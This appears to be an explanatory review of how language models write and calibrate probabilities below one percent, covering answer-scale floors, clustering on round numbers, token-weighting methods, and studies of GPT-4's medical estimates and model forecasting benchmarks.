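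A γ below 1 gives small probabilities too much weight, and a γ above 1 gives them too little. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted this formula to models' choices among 35 pairs of lotteries. The fit was poor for two of seven models, and the fitted weights were unstable. When phrases such as "highly unlikely" replaced the numbers in both options, Mistral-7B's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33. At a probability of 0.1%, a γ of 0.58 would give a weight of about 1.8%, and a γ of 1.33 would give about 0.01%. These weights are extrapolations, because the smallest probability in the lotteries was 10%, and the smallest in the test used to assign values to the phrases was 5%.

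Results from other studies differ even on the direction of the bias. *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo gave too much weight to small probabilities of losses but weighed gains accurately, in prompts that stated each gamble's expected value. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that models in a betting task treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found a similar bias when models learned about rare events from feedback, without stated probabilities. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tests probabilities as low as 0.1%, offering a choice between a 0.1% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain $5, and a matching choice between losses. In each choice, both options are worth the same on average, so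 choosing the gamble could mean that a model gives 0.1% too much weight or that it favors risk.

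## How the stated number is written and why it lands on round values

A model may have useful information about a small probability but fail to express it in its answer. It writes the number one token at a time, like any other text, and the answer format may not allow the right value.

### One token, a factor of ten

Suppose a user asks for a pump's chance of failure as a decimal and the model writes "0.001". If every digit is its own token, the model writes "0", the decimal point, "0", "0" and "1" in turn. After the decimal point, it can keep adding zeros, each of which makes the final number smaller, or write a digit from 1 to 9, which fixes the order of magnitude. Later digits matter much less. Changing 0.001 to 0.0013 raises the estimate by 30%, whereas adding a zero before the "1" cuts it tenfold.

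A close choice between two tokens can therefore produce very different answers. Suppose that after "0.00" the model gives "1" a probability of 51% and "0" a probability of 49%, and that it would follow the "0" with a "1". Software that always picks the most probable token returns 0.001. A small change in the question's wording could shift the probabilities just enough to make "0" the more probable token, which would change the answer to 0.0001. With sampling at a temperature of 1, two answers to the same question would differ tenfold about half the time.

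When a model writes a percentage, the number's order of magnitude may not be settled until the end. After writing "1", the model could still produce 1%, 10% or 100%. Adding or omitting the percent sign also changes the value a hundredfold.

Always picking the top token makes answers repeatable, but not necessarily precisely enough for small probabilities. In *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, Soru and Marshall (2025) set GPT-4o's temperature and top-p to their lowest values and found that repeated estimates stayed within 1% of each other. If that means one percentage point, answers of 0.01% and 0.9% would count as consistent.

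### Floors set by the answer scale

On an integer scale from 0 to 100, the model has to choose between 0% and 1% for the backup pump that fails once in 10,000 starts. A floor at 1% can therefore come from the answer scale alone.

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys, from "impossible" to "certain". The prompt required a single integer from 0 to 100, so no model could answer 0.5% for "very unlikely". In a variant that also asked for an explanation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sometimes misread the task. Given "almost certain", it once estimated how likely the exact text of the prompt was to occur in ordinary writing. It answered 1% and described this as improbable but not impossible. The chance of any particular long string is far below 1%, but 1 was the smallest allowed answer above 0, which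 would have meant "impossible".

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked separately what number the phrase meant. Over 150 trials, each model returned only 8 to 23 different numbers. If k possible answers are evenly spaced, each covers 100/k points, and the average distance to the nearest answer is a quarter of that. With 23 answers, this distance is 1.1 points, more than the whole range below 1%. The most consistent model, GPT-5.5, was off by 4.5 points on average, so converting a small probability into words and back would not preserve it.

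On other scales, the smallest nonzero answer is higher. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) offered models only multiples of 5. The table shows what happens if a model picks the smallest nonzero answer for an event with a reference rate of 0.01%.

| Answer scale | Smallest nonzero answer | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|
| Integers from 0 to 5 | 20% | 2,000 |
| Integers from 0 to 20 | 5% | 500 |
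| Integers from 0 to 100 | 1% | 100 |
| Percentages with one decimal place | 0.1% | 10 |
| Percentages with two decimal places | 0.01% | 1 |

Some forecasting prompts let a model state probabilities below 1%. The one in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks for a decimal between 0 and 1, so a model can write 0.0001. The prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) also accepts decimals, but its sample answers have two decimal places, and it forbids 0 and 1 unless an outcome is truly impossible or certain. A model that followed this rule and copied the two-decimal format could not give a possible outcome a probability below 0.01, or 1%.

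Models also tend to write whole numbers without being told to. In a pilot test for *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) left out the instruction to give an integer, and only about 8% of the answers contained a fraction or a range such as "85–90". The models were rating their confidence in quiz answers, where a decimal place adds little, so they might use fractions more often for rare events.

A model can round a probability to zero if no minimum is set. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, one version described the chance as "extremely low, almost zero" and output 0.000. Any estimate below 0.05% rounds to 0.000 at three decimal places. This version put 39% of its forecasts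 below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. With more training data and penalties for malformed answers, that share fell to 13%, and many of the forecasts near zero became positive.

### How strongly answers cluster

Models use few values even when the scale has many. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and more than half of its answers were exactly 95. Across four datasets, each model's five most common values made up an average of 92% of answers for Qwen3-32B and 96% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models reasoned first, these shares fell only to 89% and 90%.

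Such clustering limits how precisely a user can set a confidence cutoff. On the film reviews, discarding the 23.6% of labels with the lowest confidence left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cutoff discarded 39.7%, so a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to discard that many.

Dai and Wang tested six models on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and 85% of the answers it rated at that value were correct.

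They then changed the scale and measured how well the model's confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well it answered the questions. A score of 1 means the ratings lose none of the available information.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
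| Qwen3-235B | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The 0 to 20 scale did best for every model, and Dai and Wang recommend it as an alternative to the usual 0 to 100. It would be a poor choice for rare events because its smallest nonzero answer is 5%.

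Models rounded less on unusual scales but still favored round numbers. On a scale from 3 to 38, only 7 of the 36 possible answers are multiples of five, yet these made up 58% to 68% of each model's answers. Some models also gave answers outside the scale, including Qwen3-30B, for which 21% of answers were clearly out of range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, models did not spread their answers across it, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's answers covered only 3% of the range.

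These results measure a model's confidence in an answer it has chosen, which is usually high. The film reviews had two possible labels, and the more likely one has a probability of at least 50%, so it is unsurprising that Qwen3-32B never stated a confidence below 60% on them. Forecasts of events could be much lower, but there appears to be no published count of how often models write 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% or 0.01%. In Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, four models answered 100 forecasting questions, such as whether Ukraine would regain control of Crimea before the end of 2024. Their most common and median forecasts were close to 50%.

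If models do cluster on round values at the low end, the size of the rounding error depends on which values they favor. Rounding 93% to 95% changes the estimate by a factor of only 1.02. A model that used only 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on would be off by a factor of up to 3.2 (the square root of 10), even if it always chose the nearest value on a logarithmic scale. Adding 2% and 5%, 0.2% and 0.5%, and so on would reduce the largest error to a factor of about 1.6. If a model never wrote anything between 0 and 1%, the factor would have no upper limit.

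### Possible reasons for the round numbers

The usual explanation is that models repeat the numbers most common in their training text. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) counted percentages in part of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. It found peaks at every multiple of 5, with especially high ones at 50%, 95% and 100%, and suggests that the phrase "95% confidence interval" may contribute to the peak at 95%. But a percentage can be common in text without often being used as a probability. In the study's sample of uses of "100%", only three expressed certainty.

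Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested the explanation more directly. They compared how often numbers appear in several kinds of public text with how often commercial models gave them as confidence values when answering exam questions. The rank correlation, Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.06 to 0.47. Ignoring ties, this means that the more common of two numbers in the text was also more common in the model's answers for 53% of pairs at the low end, barely better than chance, and 74% at the high end. Training text may therefore explain some of the clustering, but the frequencies match only loosely, and the researchers could not confirm that the models had trained on these texts.

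Dai and Wang looked at the token probabilities behind the written numbers. On the scale from 0 to 100, multiples of five held 92% of the probability among LLaMA-4-Maverick's top five tokens and 94% among Qwen3-235B's. On the scale from 0 to 20, the shares fell to 67% and 70%. Dai and Wang see this as support for the training-text explanation. But a model that usually writes round numbers gives them high token probabilities whatever the cause, so the measurement cannot distinguish this explanation from others.

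The effect of number frequency also seems to change with post-training. Lovering and colleagues ran experiments with bags of marbles and estimated how common each number in the prompt was in a text collection of 3 trillion tokens. Larger gaps in frequency between the two numbers went with worse calibration in base models but better calibration in instruction-tuned models. These numbers were in the prompt, so the result is only indirect evidence about the numbers that models write.

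Models may also have learned a human convention about precision. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people say "50" for 47 to keep things simple or to signal that they are unsure, while "52" implies that the speaker has a precise figure. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which typical forecasters favored multiples of 10%, while the most accurate ones, called superforecasters, were the most likely to use steps of 1%. If a model follows the convention, "0.1%" may mean "around 0.1%", and a more exact figure would not necessarily contain more information.

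Schoenegger and colleagues told models not to favor round numbers, but the forecasts did not improve. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.011 worse than with a plain prompt, a difference small enough to be chance. Rounding may therefore reflect imprecise knowledge as well as cause error, although the Brier score would barely change if a forecast improved from 1% to 0.1%.

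The training-text explanation could be tested below one percent. Scientific papers often use 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 as thresholds for statistical significance, so models asked for decimals might overuse these values. If models instead follow everyday speech, they might prefer figures such as "1%" and "1 in a million".

### Weighting the possible digits

A stated number hides the alternatives that the model almost wrote. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* recovers some of this information by weighting each possible digit by its token probability. For a two-digit percentage, the estimate is

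Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes "95", having given the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8. Once it has written the 9, it gives the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 4, so the estimate is 91%.

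The formula treats the two digits as independent, but the probabilities for the units digit might have been different if the model had started with an 8. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for each possible tens digit. The method also assumes that each digit is a single token, which was true of the models tested but not of every tokenizer.

With Qwen3-32B, weighting increased the number of distinct values from at most 12 per dataset to at least 630. Reaching 98% accuracy on the film reviews then required discarding 28.1% of the labels instead of 39.7%. Across all four datasets, the average accuracy over all possible cutoffs rose by 2.3 percentage points and the AUROC rose from 66.1% to 67.0%, so the weighted numbers ranked answers slightly better. Their calibration error hardly changed (0.235 to 0.234), so they were no more accurate as probabilities.

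Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, avoid the problem of multiple digits by training models to answer with a single special token. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into 10, 20 or 100 equal bins, give each bin its own token, and average the bins' values, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. On a set of sentence pairs with human probability ratings, their best-trained version of Qwen2.5-14B had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the ratings, compared with 0.63 and 0.70 for two larger or commercial models that wrote out a number. Much of the gain probably comes from the training rather than the averaging.

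Equal bins also impose a minimum estimate. With 100 bins, each represented by its midpoint, the estimate cannot fall below 0.5%, even when the lowest bin has all the weight. Spacing the bins evenly in log-odds would solve this, as in calibration tests.

Soru and Marshall average GPT-4o's candidate estimates for an event as whole numbers rather than digit by digit, weighting each by its token probability. Their system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o alone. This does not show how much the weighting helped, because the system also gave the model recent news and trends and corrected its estimates using known outcomes, and the test covered only 72 forecasts.

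### Arithmetic and geometric means

All three methods use an arithmetic mean, which a little weight on a large number can dominate. Suppose a model gives 90% of its weight to "0.1%" and 10% to "5%". The arithmetic mean is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

which is almost six times the model's preferred answer. The unlikely alternative supplies 85% of the total. A geometric mean averages the logarithms instead:

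exp(0.9 × ln 0.1 + 0.1 × ln 5) ≈ 0.15, or 0.15%.

The problem gets worse as probabilities get smaller. If the model puts 99% of its weight on "0.01%" and only 1% on "5%", the arithmetic mean is about 0.06%, six times the preferred answer, while the geometric mean is about 0.011%. The arithmetic mean stays below 0.02% only if the weight on "5%" is below about 0.2%.

Which mean is better depends on what the weights represent. If the model's 10% weight on "5%" represents a 10% chance that the event's rate is 5%, then 0.59% is the correct overall probability, and the geometric mean is about four times too low. This is the reasoning behind *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), which treats an event's probability as a distribution and reports its arithmetic mean. If the weight comes from the model's tendency to write common numbers, it is noise, and the geometric mean limits its influence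 more. The published gains from weighting are all for arithmetic means, so they do not show which mean is more accurate below one percent.

The choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean matters more when the model writes numbers digit by digit. If the model writes "0.1%", a list of alternatives for the first token may show "5" with a probability of 10%, but not whether the model would have continued to 5% or 50%. If the other 90% of the probability is on 0.1%, changing the alternative from 5% to 50% raises the arithmetic mean from 0.59% to 5.1%, but the geometric mean only from 0.15% to 0.19%. The digit formula cannot produce a geometric mean, because the logarithm of a number is not the sum of separate contributions from its digits. Calculating a geometric mean requires the probabilities of complete numbers, which a user can estimate by sampling many answers.

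The geometric mean becomes zero if the model puts any weight on "0%". Replacing the zero with a tiny positive number avoids this, but the result then depends on the number chosen. If a model puts 90% of its weight on "0.1%" and 10% on "0%", replacing zero with 0.001% gives a geometric mean of 0.063%, and replacing it with 0.000001% gives 0.032%. The arithmetic mean is 0.09% in both cases. The weighted median, the value at which the running total of the weights reaches half, is 0.1% here and in the first example. Stray weight at either end does not affect it, but it is always one of the numbers the model wrote, so the estimate is as coarse as before.

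## Stated estimates compared with known rates below one percent

A model that favors round numbers might use 1% as its lowest estimate. To test this, researchers need an event with a known rate below 1% and a question that allows answers in fractions of a percent. Few studies meet both conditions. The most informative one is from 2023 and tested a model that is now several generations old.

### GPT-4 and the mammogram

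The test began as a survey of 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, reported in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021). They read short descriptions of patients and estimated how likely each patient was to have a disease before a medical test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians set the reference ranges, using systematic reviews where these existed.

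In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the survey's five cases, with a prompt that made it commit to specific probabilities. They ran each case 100 times at a temperature of 1. One case described a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no specific risk factors. The test in this case was a mammogram.

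| Chance of breast cancer | Reference range | GPT-4's median | Clinicians' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mammogram | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 3–9% | 8% | 50% |
| After a negative result | below 0.05% | 0.2% | 5% |

GPT-4 sometimes gave estimates below 1%. After a negative mammogram, half of its answwere 0.2% or lower, and a quarter were about 0.06% or lower. These estimates were still too high. Its 1% estimate before the test was four times the middle of the reference range, and its 0.2% estimate after a negative result was at least four times too high. The clinicians' median estimates were about 20 times too high before the test and at least 100 times too high after a negative result.

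The published interquartile range for GPT-4's median of 1% is "2-2", which must be a mistake, because an interquartile range always includes the median. The correct range may be 1% to 2%, which would be consistent with the reported average error of 1.2 percentage points. An answer of 1% is 0.75 points from the middle of the reference range and an answer of 2% is 1.75 points from it, so the average error would be 1.2 points if about 55 of the 100 answers were 1% and the rest were 2%.

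So GPT-4's estimates before the test were probably mostly whole numbers, while those after a negative test included values such as 0.06%. It may have recalled or guessed the earlier estimates and calculated the later ones. A test result multiplies the odds of disease by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which Morgan and colleagues' panel put between 0.05 and 0.24 for a negative mammogram. GPT-4's change from 1% to 0.2% multiplies the odds by 0.2, so its adjustment was reasonable and most of its final error came from the starting figure. The clinicians' median factor was 1.0, meaning the typical respondent did not lower the estimate after a negative mammogram.

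By the same calculation, GPT-4's answer after a positive result looks less impressive. Its estimate rose from 1% to 8%, which multiplies the odds by 8.6, but the panel's range for a positive mammogram is 13 to 33. GPT-4 started too high and then adjusted too little, and the two errors roughly canceled out. Both calculations use medians over 100 runs, so they may not describe any single answer.

GPT-4 did better when the prompt supplied the rate. One question described a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test would be positive for the one who is ill and about 50 who are not, so the chance of disease after a positive result is about 2%. After a negative result, it is zero. GPT-4's median answers were 2% and 0%, while the clinicians' were 95% and 5%. This question tests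 arithmetic, not knowledge of how common a disease is, but it shows that GPT-4 would write zero when zero was correct.

### An overestimate with a different cause

GPT-4's largest overestimate of a small probability was for a urinary tract infection. The survey described a 65-year-old man who sees a doctor about arthritis and mentions foul-smelling urine, but has no pain or difficulty urinating. Bacteria in the urine without symptoms do not count as an infection, so the reference range was 0 to 1%. GPT-4's median estimate was 26%, which is too high to be explained by a floor on its stated probabilities. After a negative urine culture, its median was 5%, while the upper end of the reference range was about 0.1%.

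Rodman and colleagues think GPT-4 accepted the question's mention of an infection without question, whereas some clinicians noticed the problem. Even so, the clinicians' medians were similar to GPT-4's, at 20% and 5%. Their average error before the test was 32 percentage points, compared with 26 for GPT-4, because their answers varied more.

A tendency to avoid answers below 1% would produce answers near 1%, so it can't explain an answer of 26%. Averaging the ratio errors from the two cases would combine a moderate bias in a starting figure with a misreading of the question. Rewording the answer scale might reduce the bias but would probably not affect the misreading.

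Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, later gave the same five cases to o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. Its estimates were similar to GPT-4's except in a heart disease case, where its estimates for a stress test were closer to the reference range. GPT-4 had put the chance of disease after a positive stress test at 69%, against a reference range of 2% to 11%. Reasoning evidently did not remove the errors in the other cases. No one appears to have published a repeat with models from 2026, and a single breast cancer case from 2023 is little evidence about how current models behave.

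People also commonly overestimate small medical risks. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* reports interviews with 414 doctors in Istanbul, whose estimates were too high in all six scenarios. The largest overestimate was for cervical cancer before any test. Models learn from text that people write, so they may have picked up the same tendency, but none of these studies tested that explanation.

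### What chatbots mean by "rare"

Patients often see small risks described in words, which the European Commission's guidelines define for the labeling of side effects. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested whether chatbots follow these definitions. In March 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots what ten such words mean as numbers, phrasing the questions as a patient might. The table gives the average answers for three of the words when the condition was mild and the question calm. The last column shows how people interpret the same words, according to an earlier review.

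| Word | Official range | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Grok 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All four | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.10% | 4.9% | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 10.6% | 12.0% | 9.5% | 15.0% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1–10% | 38.5% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 16.5% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

The chatbots' average for "rare" is 42 times the top of the official range, and their average for "uncommon" is about 12 times the top of its range. Both averages are closer to the everyday meaning than to the official one. Package leaflets use the official meaning, though the everyday one is reasonable in conversation. A side effect listed as rare should affect at most one patient in 1,000, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain the leaflet could come away believing that the risk is one in 24.

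This experiment tested how the chatbots translated words into numbers, not how accurately they estimated the rates of side effects. A chatbot could correctly state that a drug harms one patient in 5,000 and still translate "rare" as 4%. The experiment also can't show a floor in the chatbots' estimates, because it didn't ask about events with known rates. Mistranslating "rare" could lead to wrong risk estimates if a model's training data mostly describes a side effect as "rare" and the model converts that word into a number when asked for the risk. Testing this would require asking about the same side effects by name and comparing the answers with clinical data.

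The question also affected whether the models gave a number. When Jackson and colleagues did not insist on one, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 gave none in about 93% of cases, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Asking about a more severe condition multiplied the odds of an answer without a number by 3.25, and anxious wording multiplied them by 4.63. Claude gave no number in 43% of its answers to anxious questions.

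In a second experiment, which required a single probability, the severity of the side effect or anxious wording significantly changed the number in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. That count does not show whether anxious wording raised or lowered the numbers. But the official meaning of "rare" doesn't depend on severity or the patient's feelings, so the answers of a chatbot that followed the guidelines would have stayed within the same range.

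### Low forecasts

Forecasting benchmarks contain far more small probabilities than the medical studies do, but they usually report results for small and large probabilities together. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 72,136 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on future events. The questions covered 1,367 events, such as a basketball championship with one question for each team. Each event had 53 questions on average, so many of the questions probably concerned unlikely outcomes.

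The lowest bin in the study's calibration plots covers forecasts from 0 to 10%. OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, did much better in this bin than the worst-calibrated model, and the events it gave these low probabilities almost never happened. The plots can't show whether o3 was accurate below 1%, because a forecast of 1% for an event with a true rate of 0.01% would be off by less than one percentage point.

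A narrower bin could reveal such an error using existing data. If a model gave 10,000 of the questions a probability of 1%, about 100 of the events should happen if that estimate were accurate. If the true rate were 0.01%, only about one would. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than these numbers suggest because questions about the same event are related, as when one team's championship win means that all the others lose.

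Calibration can also make a uniform 1% forecast look better than it is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) discusses forecasts of a papal election. If there are 100 candidates, a forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one of the 100 will win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. If a front-runner wins, one of the five 10% forecasts (20%) comes true, and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. The second forecaster looks worse calibrated but has identified the likely winners. The lack of a winner in the 0.5% group is also little evidence against the second forecaster's estimates, which gave that result about an even chance.

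Recent models sometimes give extreme probabilities. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, for probabilities between 0 and 1. In one type of problem, the models had to judge from an inspection log which of three faults was present. For each model, between 6.6% and 9.6% of answers were at most 1% or at least 99%, and between 2.5% and 7.1% were exactly 0 or 1. These shares include both ends of the scale, so the share below 1% must be smaller.

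Some of the zeros were correct. In one set of problems, a claim was true only if all its parts were true, and the models had to estimate its probability given that one part was false, which is zero. Potash chose problems whose main answers lay between 10% and 90%, so the results provide little evidence about accuracy on rare events. They do show that current models give estimates below 1% when the format allows it. An earlier forecasting model, trained by Turtel and colleagues, also did this, giving 0.000 for an event it described as extremely unlikely.

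### Floors added by researchers

A lower limit in published data may come from the software that processed the answers. Before calculating log-odds, Potash changed every answer below 1% to 1% and every answer above 99% to 99%. The conclusions did not depend on the choice of limit, but a plot of the adjusted answers would show a sharp floor at 1% that the models did not produce.

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) used a much higher limit. It combined several models' forecasts on 113 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament, then raised any result below 5% to 5%. One question asked whether Greenland's government would announce a date for an independence referendum before July 2025. Even if every model had given this a 0.1% chance, the recorded forecast would have been 5%, which is 50 times as high.

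Researchers add these limits because log-odds and logarithmic scores can become infinite when a forecast is 0%. Morgan and colleagues had the same problem with clinicians' estimates, and replaced answers of 0% with 0.1% to calculate likelihood ratios. Such changes may have little effect on a study's overall results. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* reports that its findings were much the same without the limit. But without the original answers, readers can't find the lowest probability that a model would state.

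### Hedging and copying

A model with no fixed floor can still avoid small probabilities by pulling all its forecasts towards the middle. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models and two Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without news or market prices. They conclude that the Claude models converged on the same hedged predictions for recent events. The squared errors of pairs of Claude models had an average correlation of 0.75 on events that resolved after June 2025, compared with 0.53 on events from before 2025.

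This is indirect evidence of hedging, because models that share the same mistaken beliefs can also make similar errors. It is even weaker evidence for rare events, because the less common outcome occurred on about 32% of the recent questions. That figure comes from the Brier score of about 0.216 for always forecasting the average frequency of "yes", p, which equals p(1 − p). Such questions are much better for detecting a forecast of 40% that should be 20% than a forecast of 1% that should be 0.01%.

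Earlier results summarized by Li and colleagues also don't show a consistent tendency to hedge. Halawi and colleagues (2024) built forecasting systems that looked up information before answering and came close to the calibration of human crowds. Nel (2025) found that leading models were overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. Overconfident estimates are too close to 0% or 100%, the opposite of hedging. Both results cover all probabilities together, so a model could be well calibrated or overconfident overall and still overestimate the very lowest probabilities.

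A model may also copy a low forecast from its prompt. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes results from ForecastBench, a benchmark that shows some models the current market forecast. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. The median difference was half a percentage point, which is trivial for a forecast of 40% but would turn 0.1% into 0.6%. Yang and colleagues also included market prices in their prompts, so o3's accuracy in the lowest bin may partly reflect those prices.

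A strong overall score doesn't show whether a model's estimates below 1% are accurate. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored slightly better than market prices, by at least 0.0033. For an event with a true rate of 0.01%, lowering the forecast from 1% to the correct figure improves the Brier score by only about 0.0001 on average. A model could therefore beat the market without ever forecasting below 1%.

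### When doubt justifies a higher number

An estimate above the calculated risk is not always a mistake. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. As Ord and colleagues point out, that is the chance of a disaster if the analysis is right. The analysis might rest on a bad theory, leave out something important or contain an arithmetic error. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

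P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The first term on the right can't be negative, so

P(X) ≥ P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The probability of the disaster is at least the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of the disaster if it is flawed. If both are 1%, this minimum is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both, which gives a probability of just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analysis's figure.

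Error rates in research and medicine suggest that such doubts are realistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study that found that about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers had been formally retracted. It estimated that the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Even in hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. Errors can also enter an argument at several stages. If a theory, the model built on it and the calculation are each 99% reliable, the whole argument is sound only about 97% of the time.

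If the argument for an estimate of one in a billion fails, nearly any other estimate will be higher, because there is almost no room below it. Near 50%, doubt about the argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it. Such doubt matters much less for larger risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but only raises a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

For the same reason, a model should avoid writing 0% for most real events. An argument that X is impossible sets P(X | A) to zero, but P(X) stays above zero if the argument could be wrong and X could happen in that case. The exception is a question of pure logic, such as the one about a test that never misses a case, where the wording rules out the event.

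How much higher the estimate should be depends on the question. Take the backup pump that fails once in 10,000 starts according to the plant's records. If there is a 1% chance that the records are badly wrong, and a 1% chance of failure on the next start if they are, the overall probability is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.02%.

Doubt about the records doubles the estimate. Raising it to 1% would require much stronger doubts, such as a 10% chance that the records are wrong and nearly a 10% chance of failure if they are. A second, independent set of records would reduce the doubt. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%, and the bound falls to one in a million.

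A fixed floor would also produce probabilities that contradict each other. In a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.01% chance of winning. A model with a floor of 1% would give each ticket a 1% chance, for a total of 10,000%. Doubting that the draw is fair doesn't remove the contradiction, because the chances must add up to 100% whenever exactly one ticket wins, even if the draw is rigged.

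The effect of a floor also depends on the period a question covers. If the plant starts the pump every day, a failure rate of 0.01% per start means about a 3.6% chance of at least one failure in a year. A model with a 1% floor would leave that figure unchanged if the engineer asked about the year. But if the engineer asked about a single day, the model would raise 0.01% to 1%, which implies a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year.

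Caution also doesn't justify estimates that are consistently too high. If a model's doubts are well founded, some of the events it considers nearly impossible will happen, and its higher estimates will match the observed frequency over many questions. In the mammogram case, the reference range came from research on patients, yet GPT-4's median was four times too high. Doubt would justify 1% if, for example, GPT-4 had a 10% chance of being wrong about the published rate and the true rate in that case were nearly 8%. That is as high as the risk it gave for a woman with a positive mammogram.

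## How question format and reference examples change a small estimate

Alongside a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. The institute then asked the same group again, but showed them examples of events with known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and had them fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

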